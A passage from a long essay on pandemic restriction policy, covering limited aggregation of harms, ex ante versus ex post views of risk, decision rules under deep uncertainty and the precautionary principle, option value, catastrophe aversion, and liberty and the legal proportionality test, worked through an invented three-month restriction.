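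A more promising explanation is that drivers benefit from fast roads and accept the risks. Norcross answers that many victims are children or pedestrians, and that others die from exhaust fumes without going near a car. This is a fair answer, but it covers only some of the victims. For most adults, higher speed limits mean a slightly faster journey and a slightly higher risk of death, and people often accept such trades for themselves. A defender of limited aggregation can therefore say that higher speed limits benefit each driver on balance, while the baby gets nothing from the cure. This reply assumes that a tiny risk of death gives someone only a weak claim, and supporters of limited aggregation disagree about that.

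Norcross also builds a chain of harms, each slightly milder than the last. Some number of mutilations is worse than one death, and some larger number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations. The chain continues through broken ankles and mild sprains to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, so that A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then enough headaches are worse than a death. Rejecting any step is hard. Someone who rejects the first, for example, must say that one death is worse than the mutilation of everyone else in the universe.

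Voorhoeve answers that his procedure concerns what to choose, and that choices need not form such a chain. In one case he discusses, a decision-maker can save one person from death, a thousand people from paraplegia, or a billion people from losing a finger. Suppose a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. If only the paraplegias and the fingers are at stake, the procedure favours saving the fingers. If the dying person could also be saved, the fingers no longer count, and the procedure favours preventing the paraplegias. Critics find it absurd that the option of saving the dying person changes the decision when that person is not saved.

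Voorhoeve compares this to a promise. Suppose you have a spare room, and you may decline to house an asylum seeker because of the disruption. Then a friend to whom you once promised the room asks to stay. You may no longer leave the room empty, but you may give it to the asylum seeker, since that does far more good than keeping the promise. The promise rules out leaving the room empty even if you break it. Tomlin finds such replies convincing, and they do make the pattern less strange. In practice, though, an official who compared the options two at a time would go round in a circle, preferring the paraplegics to the dying person, the fingers to the paraplegics, and the dying person to the fingers. Governments often compare policies in pairs, but one that used this rule would have to consider all its options at once.

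### Mixed groups

In the examples so far, everyone on the same side faces the same loss. Tomlin shows that problems can arise when people on the same side face different losses. He assumes that saving ten people from severe impairment outweighs saving one from death, that saving ten from mild impairment outweighs saving one from severe impairment, and that mild impairment is not relevant to death.

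A lifeboat can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment, and the crew heads for the 100. Then the crew learns that someone in the larger group is also dying. If a claim counts only when it is close enough in severity to the gravest claim on either side, the 100 mild impairments no longer count. Under this rule, the crew should turn round and save the ten, because their severe impairments now outweigh the one death. Tomlin calls this a violation of the Principle of Addition, which says that adding a claim to a group cannot make the group less worth saving.

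One repair is to compare each claim only with the gravest claim on the opposing side. Suppose one person is dying, ten others face severe impairment, and the ten narrowly win. Now add one person with a mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion such people to the other. The single mild claim counts because the gravest claim against it is a severe impairment, but the billion identical claims do not count because they compete with a death. The one extra person could therefore tip the decision to the dying person's side, despite the billion people with the same impairment on the other. Tomlin tries two more rules, finds that each fails in some case, and fears that no rule can avoid both kinds of failure. Hart argues in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that limited aggregation survives a similar dilemma about adding and merging groups.

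This problem arises less with lockdowns than with lifeboats, because lockdown decisions usually involve deaths on both sides, some from the virus and others from delayed treatment. If those deaths are equally grave, the two rules agree, because both require each claim to be close enough in gravity to a death.

### A small chance of death for everyone

Under public policies, each person typically faces a tiny chance of death and a certain small loss, rather than one person facing death and many others facing headaches. In a large population, somebody will almost certainly die. Supporters of limited aggregation disagree about whether the relevant claim is the tiny chance that each person faces beforehand or the death that somebody suffers afterwards.

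Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view, which discounts each person's claim by the probability of the harm. In his central example, a virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 fully protects 999 children in 1,000 but fails in the rest, so about 1,000 children will die. Yet every parent, thinking only of their own child, could reasonably prefer Vaccine 2. Frick concludes that the government can justify Vaccine 2 to each child without adding up benefits or harms across children.

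On the ex post view, the government should choose Vaccine 1, because some children will die under Vaccine 2, while no child will lose more than the use of a leg under Vaccine 1. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defends this view by arguing that discounting claims has implications few opponents of plain aggregation could accept. For example, suppose a test could show which 1,000 children Vaccine 2 would fail. Once identified, those children would have overwhelming claims against it, so a government that preferred Vaccine 2 would have a reason not to run the test. Hammitt and Treich found that prices for risk are sensitive to information in the same way.

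*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a compromise that discounts a person's claim when the harm depends on real chance, but not when people simply don't know who will be harmed. If a child's genes already guarantee that the vaccine will fail, that child has a full-strength claim even though nobody knows who the child is. This removes the reason to avoid a test that would identify the child. But the compromise also depends on facts that officials seldom have during an epidemic, such as how much hidden vulnerability and chance exposure each contribute to deaths.

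The ex post view also has difficulties. On this view, as Zameska describes it, an outcome counts at its full value regardless of its probability. Taken literally, that would make flying hard to justify, because a plane might fall on somebody who never flies.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives an argument that challenges both the ex ante and ex post views. It is better that one person die than that five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, since that risk would kill about five of them. It is also better that five million people each take such a risk than that they all have a headache for a day. Together, these judgements imply that one death is better than five million headaches. To avoid this conclusion, people must reject a judgement that most find obvious. Someone who takes the ex ante view can reject the first, because a certain death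 gives a far stronger claim than a one-in-a-million risk. Someone who takes the ex post view can reject the second, because about five people would die to prevent the headaches.

Repeated decisions make the problem worse. *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (Dougherty 2013) observes that exposing someone to a tiny risk of death to cure that same person's headache seems acceptable, but if doctors keep doing it, somebody will probably die. *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020) uses risk to argue that no partly aggregative view can be adequate.

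A hypothetical doctor has five million patients with migraines and a drug that cures a migraine but kills one patient in a million. Each patient, fully informed, wants the drug, and she seems right to prescribe it in each case taken alone. After five million prescriptions, the expected number of deaths is five, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. But limited aggregation forbids trading five lives for five million migraine cures in a single choice. To avoid that trade, she would have to refuse patients a treatment that is in their interests, or stop at some point and tell the next patient that too many strangers have already had it.

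Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same problem arises even without risk. Wu argues that Horton has shown a conflict between limited aggregation and certain principles about choices made over time, and that those principles are false for independent reasons. People can make a series of permissible choices that together produce a result they could not permissibly have chosen in one step. This may help the doctor, who sees her patients one at a time, but it is less help to a government, which issues one order for everybody and can estimate the total before it starts. A government using limited aggregation must therefore still choose between the ex ante and ex post versions.

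### Back to the three-month restriction

The invented restriction costs ten million people $1,200 each and gives them three dull months. It prevents 5,000 expected deaths but leaves 20,000 people with lasting depression or no job. On the ex post view, most of the $12 billion is left out of the comparison. A person may not let a stranger die to avoid three dull months, and for most people the same seems true of losing $1,200. But $1,200 could mean eviction for a household with no savings, and then its claim might count.

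The 20,000 are harder to dismiss. Someone facing years of severe depression could probably justify putting their own rescue ahead of a stranger's life, as Voorhoeve's paraplegic can, but someone who loses a job and finds another within a year probably could not. The table uses an illustrative split of the 20,000, with 5,000 having lasting depression and 15,000 losing their jobs. It shows the number of relevant losses per death prevented.

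| Losses that count | Severe (20,000 deaths) | Expected (5,000 deaths) | Mild (1,250 deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression and job loss | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Depression only | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

If it takes ten of these losses to outweigh a death, as Tomlin assumes for severe impairment, the restriction fails only if the disease is mild and lost jobs count. The real number could be lower, since the people saved have about ten years left and step 3 gives them weaker claims than a young adult would have. The verdict now depends on how many people suffer each kind of loss, which an average doesn't show. If the whole $12 billion fell on 20,000 people, each would lose $600,000, but the average across the country would still be $1,200. Adding up the money treats this as equal to everyone losing $1,200, while limited aggregation may ignore the small losses and give great weight to the large ones. Governments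 therefore also have a strong reason to compensate people who lose their livelihoods, because compensation turns a few grave losses into many small tax bills.

On the ex ante view, if everyone faces the same risks, each person's expected gains and losses are the national totals divided by ten million. The policy therefore passes or fails for each person in each unit just as it does for the nation, so limited aggregation gives the same result as comparing the totals.

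Limited aggregation can make a difference when the risks are unequal. Suppose all the deaths would occur among 500,000 old people, each with a one-in-100 chance of dying. An old person's expected net gain from the restriction is then 0.65 WELLBYs, thirteen times the 0.05 that a younger person loses. If the younger people's losses are too small to be relevant, limited aggregation favours the restriction. If they are relevant, it opposes the restriction, because the 9.5 million younger people would lose a total of 475,000 WELLBYs while the old would gain 325,000. Three dull months may be irrelevant when weighed against a death but relevant when weighed against a 1% chance of one. Discounting for risk therefore weakens the protection against trivial losses that made limited aggregation attractive.

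### Philosophers on lockdown

John and Curran (2021), in *Costa, cancer and coronavirus*, apply a contractualist version of limited aggregation to the COVID-19 lockdowns. They imagine a representative of the coffee chain Costa bringing the prime minister's office evidence that very many people are slightly annoyed at missing their daily coffee. A cost-benefit analysis has found lockdown only just worthwhile, and including the annoyance would reverse the result. John and Curran think officials should ignore this evidence because missing a coffee is irrelevant to a decision about deaths, although a child's missed schooling is relevant.

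They start from a strict lockdown of everyone, which they justify as a defence against people who might spread the disease, and then ask which groups have the strongest complaints against it. Schoolchildren, who lose education and face little risk from the virus, might propose that schools reopen. The government should agree if no other group has a stronger complaint against reopening than the children have against staying at home. The same reasoning could justify looser rules in a city with few infections than in one with many.

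Lockdown can also cause deaths by delaying cancer diagnoses, so John and Curran allow some adding up of complaints. In their example, ending lockdown would give a million older people a complaint of strength 0.4, while continuing it would give 500,000 potential cancer patients a complaint of strength 0.7. The totals are 400,000 and 350,000, so lockdown should continue, although each cancer patient has the stronger complaint. If there were fewer than 875,000 older people, lockdown should end. John and Curran acknowledge that the strengths are arbitrary, and modest errors in them would be enough to reverse the decision.

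On their ex ante view, it also matters how the cancer risk is spread. People's complaints may count if delays put a few of them at high risk, but may be irrelevant if delays slightly raise the risk for a very large number, even if just as many die. Many readers will find this hard to accept, since those who die in the second case lose as much as those who die in the first.

John and Curran offer their approach as a framework for political argument, and do not reach a definite verdict on when schools should have reopened or on the confinement of students in Manchester. Li (2022), in *Why Draconian Lockdown is Unjustified*, is more critical of a particular policy, China's zero-COVID lockdowns. The government often defended them by pointing to the country's low death toll. Li argues that a crude appeal to the number of lives saved may fail to respect the separateness of persons, the idea that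 a benefit to one person does not make up for a loss to another. The lockdowns also put some people at risk of dying from other causes, and those people could complain of a loss as grave as any that the policy prevented.

John and Curran assess the complaints of an average schoolchild or an average older person, which weakens their method because limited aggregation should improve on averages. They do this on the ground that governments must make rules for groups and may have to close all schools or none. But a child confined with a violent parent has a much stronger complaint than the average child, and governments can sometimes make finer distinctions. In 2020, England kept schools open for vulnerable children while closing them to most others.

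## Guarding against the worst outcome when probabilities are unknown

To calculate an expected value, a government needs a probability for every outcome. In the invented example, the chance of severe disease was 20%, but in the first weeks of a real epidemic, a government may have only a few case reports from abroad and several models that give different results. Some economists and philosophers think it should then use a decision rule that does not rely on any single set of probabilities.

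The law professor Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, discusses such rules at length in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2024). The paper takes up a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each drew in 1921. Knightian uncertainty is the form of deep uncertainty in which people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for saying how likely each one is. This can happen because the event is new or because it depends on many interacting causes. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could, if pressed, give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the number.

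Sunstein calls it arbitrary to treat every possibility as equally likely when probabilities are unknown, because having no reason to think one outcome likelier than another is not evidence that they are equally likely. The resulting probabilities also depend on how the outcomes are divided. If the disease is either severe or mild, the chance of a severe one is 50%, but splitting "mild" into "mild" and "very mild" lowers that chance to 33%.

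### Three rules

Let V(a, s) be the total value of option a if the world turns out to be in state s. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which means the option with the highest value of

minₛ V(a, s).

Minimax regret starts from the shortfall between an option and the best choice in hindsight,

R(a, s) = max_b V(b, s) − V(a, s),

where b ranges over all the options. It picks the option whose largest regret, maxₛ R(a, s), is smallest. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, while minimax regret requires numbers for how much better one outcome is than another.

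Maxmin expected utility allows for partial knowledge of the probabilities. The decision-maker keeps a whole set C of probability distributions, works out an option's expected value under each, and judges the option by the lowest:

J(a) = min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) V(a, s).

If C contains a single distribution, this is the expected-value rule. If C contains every possible distribution, it is maximin.

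*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions must choose as if they followed this formula. Most of the conditions are standard, such as being able to rank all options consistently, but two are less familiar. The first is uncertainty aversion. Suppose an urn holds blue and green balls in unknown proportions. A woman may be indifferent between a prize if she draws blue and the same prize if she draws green, yet prefer to toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, because the coin gives her an even chance whatever the urn contains. Someone with a single probability for blue would have no reason to want the coin. The second condition, certainty-independence, requires that mixing two options with the same sure outcome should not change which is better. The theorem shows that a cautious person can be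 consistent, but it does not settle how wide a government should make C.

### The invented restriction at $4 million a death

At an intermediate value of $4 million a death, the forecast affects whether the hypothetical restriction is worthwhile, though it did not at $13 million a death or $40,000 a life year. The restriction saves $80 billion if the disease is severe and $5 billion if it is mild, and costs $12 billion either way. The table shows losses in billions of dollars, excluding deaths that would happen with or without the restriction.

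| Option | Loss if severe | Loss if mild | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 12 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Do not restrict | 80 | 5 | 80 | 68 |

If p is the chance of severe disease, the expected-value rule favours the restriction when 80p + 5(1 − p) is more than 12, or when p is above about 9.3%. Maximin and minimax regret both favour it whenever p is above zero, because neither formula contains p.

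The verdict of maxmin expected utility depends on the range of probabilities considered. Sunstein suggests that officials might be able to say only that the chance of catastrophe from a pandemic is between 2% and 30%. The expected loss without the order is then between $6.5 billion and $27.5 billion, and the rule favours restricting because it uses the higher figure. With a range of 1% to 5%, the higher figure is $8.75 billion, and the rule opposes restricting. Only the top of the range affects the verdict here, so the policy debate becomes a debate about how pessimistic a forecast has to be before officials may ignore it.

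Maximin and minimax regret can give different answers when the restriction costs more. Under maximin, the restriction would be justified at any cost below $80 billion. Under minimax regret, the limit would be $42.5 billion, the point at which restricting for a mild disease would be as large a mistake as failing to restrict for a severe one. The expected-value rule would give the same limit if both cases were equally likely, because with two options and two states, minimax regret always gives the same answer as assigning equal probabilities. Someone who finds equal probabilities arbitrary therefore has reason to be uneasy about minimax regret too.

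Maximin can even reject a precaution. Suppose the restriction might fail, so that a severe disease kills just as many people with it as without it. The worst outcome of restricting is then a loss of $92 billion, from the deaths plus the wasted $12 billion. That is worse than the deaths alone, so maximin rejects the restriction. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the same structure. Adding iron acetate may save the lake, may be unnecessary, or may poison land animals while the lake dies anyway. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, which Hansson thinks is the precautionary choice, but minimax regret favours treating it. Maximin's answer seems wrong for epidemics, since almost any protective measure might fail, and a rule that rejects measures for that reason would reject most vaccines. Minimax regret still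 favours the restriction, because the regret if it fails is only $12 billion.

### Who is right about the gap

Supporters of expected value think restricting at any chance above zero is reckless with other people's money. Suppose the country faces 100 alarms, each with a 1% chance of being severe, and restricts every time. It would spend $1,200 billion to save about $575 billion. Sunstein raises the related objection that a society may face 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards, and spending heavily to remove a few may leave nothing for other hazards that are nearly certain and very bad. In the invented country, fifty precautions as expensive as this restriction would use up a year's national income.

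Defenders of maximin can answer that the calculation about 100 alarms assumes somebody knows the chance is 1%, which they deny. Their rule is meant for a government with no good reason to put the chance at 1% rather than 30%. For the same reason, Sunstein rejects the common complaint that maximin shows infinite risk aversion.

Milton Friedman and other economists have denied that there are situations in which probabilities are unknown. They argue that people's choices show which probabilities they are using, so a minister who declines to restrict is treating the chance of severe disease as below 9.3%. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, and this does not show that the dogs know the odds. He is right that choosing does not require knowing the odds, but the minister still has to choose, and needs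 only to judge whether the chance is above or below 9.3%. That is much easier if the plausible range is 1% to 5% than if it is 2% to 30%. Sunstein concedes that complete ignorance of the odds is rare in regulation and that officials can often give some range, so the disagreement mostly concerns cases in which the range includes the 9.3% break-even point.

A person can also give extra weight to bad outcomes when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) calls this risk-avoidance, distinguishes it from dislike of unknown odds, and argues that it gives the precautionary principle a better foundation. One such rule squares the chance of escaping the worst outcome, so a 95% chance counts as about 90%. In the example, this lowers the break-even chance of severe disease from 9.3% to 4.8%. The rule is moderately cautious and does not require a government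 to spend $12 billion on every remote possibility.

### Making the precautionary principle precise

Officials cite the precautionary principle and rarely mention maximin by name. The principle holds that a government may or should act against a serious threat before it is scientifically established. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This wording does not specify how serious the threat must be or what evidence is enough.

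In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a version with definite conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, a decision-maker should use maximin when

1. probabilities are unavailable or extremely insecure;
2. the decision-maker cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and
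4. the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The invented restriction can meet these conditions early in an epidemic. By not restricting, the country would gain at most $7 billion, or $700 a person, about 1% of a year's income, and would risk 20,000 deaths. If the order cost $50 billion, the possible gain would be $4,500 a person and the second condition would probably fail. Gardiner's principle would then not apply, though plain maximin would still favour the order. Even when the average gain is small, some people care a great deal about it, such as the 15,000 who lose their jobs.

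Sunstein objects that the second condition makes the principle nearly trivial, because everyone agrees that people should accept a small loss to avoid a disaster. This seems too quick, since governments sometimes refuse to make even small sacrifices because nobody has proved the danger. But the objection is fair for the policies people argue about most, where precaution requires large ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) raises a different objection to Gardiner, arguing that a handful of precautionary practices in navigation match people's intuitions better than his single principle does.

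The philosopher Daniel Steel (2015) proposes a procedure rather than a single fixed rule. It starts from the principle that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. Officials then write a rule for the case at hand, in the form "if there is evidence of strength K for a harm of type H, take precaution M." The rule must be consistent, meaning that it must not forbid the precaution when applied to the precaution's own harms. It must also be efficient, meaning that officials must choose the least burdensome precaution that passes the consistency test.

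Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argued for special precautions against worst cases when catastrophic outcomes are possible. According to the 2024 article, maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither option has a far better upside, and following the rule does not itself cause very large losses. Checking these conditions amounts to a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities.

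Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions depends mostly on how large its benefits could be. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that calls for a maximin approach to regulation. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. If the gains are that large, the second condition also fails, at least for a measure that would lose them rather than just delay them.

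### When acting and not acting might both be disastrous

The best-known objection to precaution is that it forbids everything. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) considers a strong principle that requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so the principle forbids them all.

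The objection works against a rule that bans any option that could lead to disaster. Suppose the restriction might interrupt food supplies and cause 30,000 deaths, while the disease might cause 20,000 without it. The rule would ban both restricting and not restricting, leaving the government no permissible option. Maximin does not have this problem, because it tells the government to choose the option with the less bad worst outcome, which here means not imposing the restriction.

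But anyone who can imagine a worse disaster on the other side can reverse the verdict. Gardiner's fourth condition is meant to prevent this. Under it, officials should ignore the famine unless there is credible evidence that it could happen, such as low grain stocks or a transport system that the order would shut down. This condition excludes idle speculation, but it does not help officials choose between two credible disasters.

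Steel's consistency test goes further, usefully requiring officials to apply the same standard of evidence to the disease and the remedy. Suppose officials start with the rule "If a plausible mechanism could cause 10,000 deaths, impose the restriction." The restriction could plausibly cause as many deaths by delaying cancer care, so the same reasoning rules it out. Officials might then demand stronger evidence, such as deaths already observed in another country. If the disease meets that standard and the delayed care does not, the restriction passes. If both meet it, officials must look for another precaution, perhaps an order that keeps cancer clinics open.

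Defenders also say the dangers are seldom balanced in practice. Steel looked at alleged cases of excessive precaution and found that many involved no regulation at all, while most of the rest involved limited, easily reversed measures, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This history supports a lower standard of evidence for labels, but it provides little evidence about confining ten million people, which is expensive and not fully reversible.

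These replies do not answer a more technical objection. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends earlier proofs by Martin Peterson that precise precautionary rules conflict with other reasonable rules of choice. Under one such precautionary rule, a government may not choose an option that is more likely than its rival to end in catastrophe, but may choose either if the two are equally likely to do so. If two orders carry the same risk of catastrophe but one is less likely to cause mass unemployment, the rule lets the government choose either, although by common sense it should choose the one with the lower risk to jobs. Stewart shows that the conflict remains when people cannot compare all the probabilities or values involved.

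Stewart admits that a defender of precaution could drop the part about equal risks and use jobs as a tie-breaker, though a second theorem in the same paper doesn't rely on that part. Dropping it also leaves an extreme rule, under which a government would have to accept any amount of unemployment to lower the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.999%. The versions that avoid this result let officials weigh how much a policy reduces risk against the harm it causes. This makes precaution workable, but also more like the cost-benefit analysis it was supposed to replace.

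### The value of keeping a choice open

Irreversibility is a reason for caution even for people who are not pessimistic. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when an outcome is uncertain and more information may arrive, an option that can be undone has extra value over one that cannot. Economists call this extra value "option value" or "quasi-option value". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rainforest, which a country can leave standing now and still log later, but cannot restore once it has been logged.

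Suppose the invented restriction comes in monthly steps that cost $4 billion each. The chance of severe disease is 8%, a little below the break-even point, and after one month everyone will know whether the disease is severe. A restriction that ends after one month prevents no deaths, because the disease returns. One that starts a month late prevents only a quarter of the deaths, saving $20 billion if the disease is severe.

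Committing to all three months has an expected value of 0.08 × 80 + 0.92 × 5 − 12, which is −$1 billion. But the government can restrict for one month and continue only if the disease is severe. That plan gains $68 billion in the severe case and loses $4 billion in the mild one:

0.08 × 68 − 0.92 × 4 = $1.76 billion.

The $2.76 billion difference is the value of being able to stop. Waiting a month and restricting only if the disease is severe is worth 0.08 × (20 − 8), or $0.96 billion. Restricting early with the option to stop is therefore the best plan, although committing to three months of restrictions is not worthwhile.

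The result changes if the restriction's harm is hard to reverse. Suppose many firms go bankrupt in the first month of any order, so that month costs $6 billion and each later month costs $3 billion. Three months still cost $12 billion in total.

| Plan | Expected value, even costs | Expected value, early bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | $0 | $0 |
| Commit to three months | −$1 billion | −$1 billion |
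| Restrict now, continue only if severe | $1.76 billion | −$0.08 billion |
| Wait a month, restrict only if severe | $0.96 billion | $0.88 billion |

It is now better to wait, because lifting the order no longer undoes much of its harm, while the deaths are as permanent as before. Lost schooling and broken careers can make the harm permanent, just as bankruptcies can. Calling a restriction "temporary" therefore does not show that its effects are reversible. The government may be able to reduce the permanent harm, for instance with loans that keep firms in business.

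Option value also depends on officials learning something while they wait. If a month of restriction leaves them as uncertain as before, they will face the same choice again after spending $4 billion. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) finds that, for new technologies, the rule with the best worst-case guarantee lets developers experiment freely up to a hard limit, which the regulator can adjust as it learns.

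### Ten thousand deaths at once

Some people think 10,000 deaths in one disaster are worse than 10,000 deaths in separate accidents. Dutch guidelines for hazardous installations reflect this kind of preference. They accept an accident that kills ten times as many people only if it is a hundred times less likely, although making it ten times less likely would keep the expected number of deaths the same.

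The best argument for this preference is that a disaster causes harm beyond the deaths themselves. Ten thousand deaths in one town may close its hospital, bankrupt its employers and leave children with no relatives to take them in, while the same number spread across a country would leave every town functioning. An epidemic can also kill so quickly that hospitals turn away patients with other illnesses.

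Opponents reply that whether people die together or separately, each victim loses a life and each family loses someone. They would count the ruined town separately as an extra harm rather than give every death in it more weight. This seems the better method, because the extra harm does not rise predictably with the number of dead. An analyst who raises the number of deaths in an event to the power of 1.2, for example, will count 10,000 deaths in one disaster as equal to about 63,000 separate deaths. A government that followed this formula would let 60,000 people die in ordinary accidents to prevent one disaster that killed 10,000. An analyst who uses the formula and also counts the closed hospital counts the same harm twice.

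Aversion to large disasters can also conflict with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose a government can either let one of two people die for certain while the other is safe, or let each face a separate 50% risk of death. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, and many people think the equal risks are fairer. But the equal risks carry a one-in-four chance that both die. Someone who judges results only by the number of deaths, and thinks two deaths are more than twice as bad as one, must prefer to let one person die for certain.

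In the invented example, a power of 1.2 makes each death in the severe case count 1.74 times as much as a death in the mild one. If mild-case deaths stay at $4 million, the break-even chance of severe disease falls from 9.3% to 5.2%. The preference therefore matters when the chance is near the break-even point, but it does not justify restrictions whenever the chance is above zero. Applying it also requires deciding what counts as one event. An explosion clearly does, but an epidemic that kills people over two years, in thousands of hospitals and homes, could count as one disaster or as many separate deaths, and the formula does not determine which.

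## Treating liberty as a limit, not only a cost

Suppose the invented restriction makes it an offence to leave home without a good reason. The calculations so far have not counted the lost freedom as a loss in itself. People who object to the restriction on grounds of liberty can mean different things. Some mean that freedom makes lives go better, so losing it is one more cost for the government to weigh. Others think freedom is worth having even when losing it makes nobody less happy. Still others think a government may not impose certain restrictions, even if their benefits outweigh their costs.

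### A cost, a value or a constraint

The best reason to think freedom can be given a dollar value is that people often give some of it up for safety. Bertram (2020), in *Freedom, lockdown, and COVID-19*, accepts that compulsory distancing reduces negative liberty, the range of things people can legally do, but adds that most people think this loss is reasonable to accept to reduce the threat from the virus. How much freedom can be worth before the restriction's costs exceed its benefits depends on the value of a prevented death. At $4 million a death, the expected benefits exceed the costs by $8 billion, or $800 per person, before counting lost freedom. The costs would be greater if people valued a month of being free to go out at more than about $267. At $13 million a death, that threshold rises to about $1,770 a month.

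This approach can miss a loss of liberty. Suppose a novelist never leaves her flat while finishing a book, so the order reduces neither her income nor her life satisfaction. Yet the police may now stop her if she tries to go out, and many people would say she has lost something. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people develop judgement and character by choosing for themselves, and that everyone learns from other people's experiments in living. He thought freedom served human welfare in the long run, but a survey taken during the three months would miss these benefits.

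Valuing freedom for its own sake can also be a reason to restrict it. Oberman (2022), in *Freedom and viruses*, points out that viruses restrict freedom too, so a lockdown that protects people from a virus also protects some of their freedom. The invented restriction limits ten million people for a quarter of a year, or 2.5 million person-years in total, and saves 50,000 expected life years. If freedom were measurable as a share of what a person is able to do, and only deaths counted, the order would increase total freedom as long as it took away less than 2% of each person's freedom. In the severe case, the threshold would be 8%. Illness and fear of infection also keep people at home, so the true thresholds are higher, but a strict stay-at-home order could easily exceed them.

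Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) rejects treating liberty as a cost to be weighed against other harms. Nozick described rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, even the goal of protecting rights. He gave the example of a mob that will violate many people's rights unless the authorities punish a man they know to be innocent. On his view, they may not punish the man, even though doing so would reduce the total number of violations. His reason is the separateness of persons, which he took to mean that nobody may use one person's life as a resource for others. He left open whether a government could break a constraint to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror", which is the question that matters most in a severe epidemic.

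Even a strict limit on state interference does not protect conduct that endangers other people. Mill's harm principle permits society to use force against a competent adult only "to prevent harm to others". It allows officials to quarantine an infected traveller, but not to confine a hermit for his own good. But driving endangers others too, and few people want to ban it. Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. On this view, driving can be acceptable because drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone gains from the roads.

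Somebody could defend ordinary life during an epidemic in the same way, since people who go out may infect one another but all enjoy going out. White, van Basshuysen and Frisch (2021) reply in *When is Lockdown Justified?* that older and sicker people bear far more of the risk and benefit less, because many of them feel forced to stay at home. Overwhelmed hospitals would then endanger everyone else. This is a good argument for closing nightclubs but a poor one for banning solitary walks, which expose nobody to infection.

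Nozick would allow a ban on risky conduct only if the people it makes safer compensate those it disadvantages, such as an epileptic forbidden to drive because a seizure might kill someone. By the same reasoning, a government could close restaurants during an epidemic if it compensated those who lost by the closure.

### The proportionality test

Courts in many countries allow governments to restrict liberty, but they don't treat its loss as just another harm to weigh against the benefits. When a government restricts a basic right, judges in Germany, Canada, the United Kingdom and elsewhere use versions of a four-step test.

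1. The government must have a legitimate aim, such as preventing deaths.
2. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim.
3. It must be the least restrictive means, so no milder measure would achieve the aim about as well.
4. The benefit must be in balance with the harm to the right.

A measure must pass every step, and the government usually has to show that it does. Cost-benefit analysis has no sequence of steps to pass and doesn't place the burden of proof on the government. Suppose the government could shield only the 500,000 old people who face all the risk of death, with home deliveries and separate staff for nursing homes. This would prevent the same 5,000 expected deaths as confining everyone, but cost $14 billion instead of $12 billion. An analyst who put no price on liberty would choose the general confinement order because it is cheaper, but a judge would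 probably reject it at the third step because shielding leaves 9.5 million people free.

If shielding prevented only 4,500 deaths, the general order might pass the third step, since shielding would no longer work as well. The judge would then have to decide whether preventing 500 more deaths justified confining 9.5 million more people. This last step resembles cost-benefit analysis, except that judges compare the seriousness of the two harms without a common unit. Judges can therefore consider values an analyst cannot price, but their decisions are harder to predict or check.

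Joffe and Redman (2021), in *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, argued that Canada had a milder alternative to locking down everyone, which was to protect those most at risk. They noted that people aged 70 or over accounted for 89% of the country's COVID-19 deaths by March 2021, and that more than 70% of all deaths occurred in long-term care homes. White and colleagues doubt that shielding works that well, because even careful older people are more exposed when a virus spreads freely around them. Joffe and Redman also think lockdowns did little to reduce transmission. If so, lockdowns would fail at the second step.

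Public health planners use similar principles. A Canadian guideline for influenza pandemics calls for "proportionality, reciprocity and flexibility" when officials consider restrictive measures. Sikkema quotes it in *the unlawfulness of lockdown* to argue against the COVID-19 orders. Reciprocity usually means that society supports the people who bear the burden, much as Nozick required.

### How much evidence a government needs

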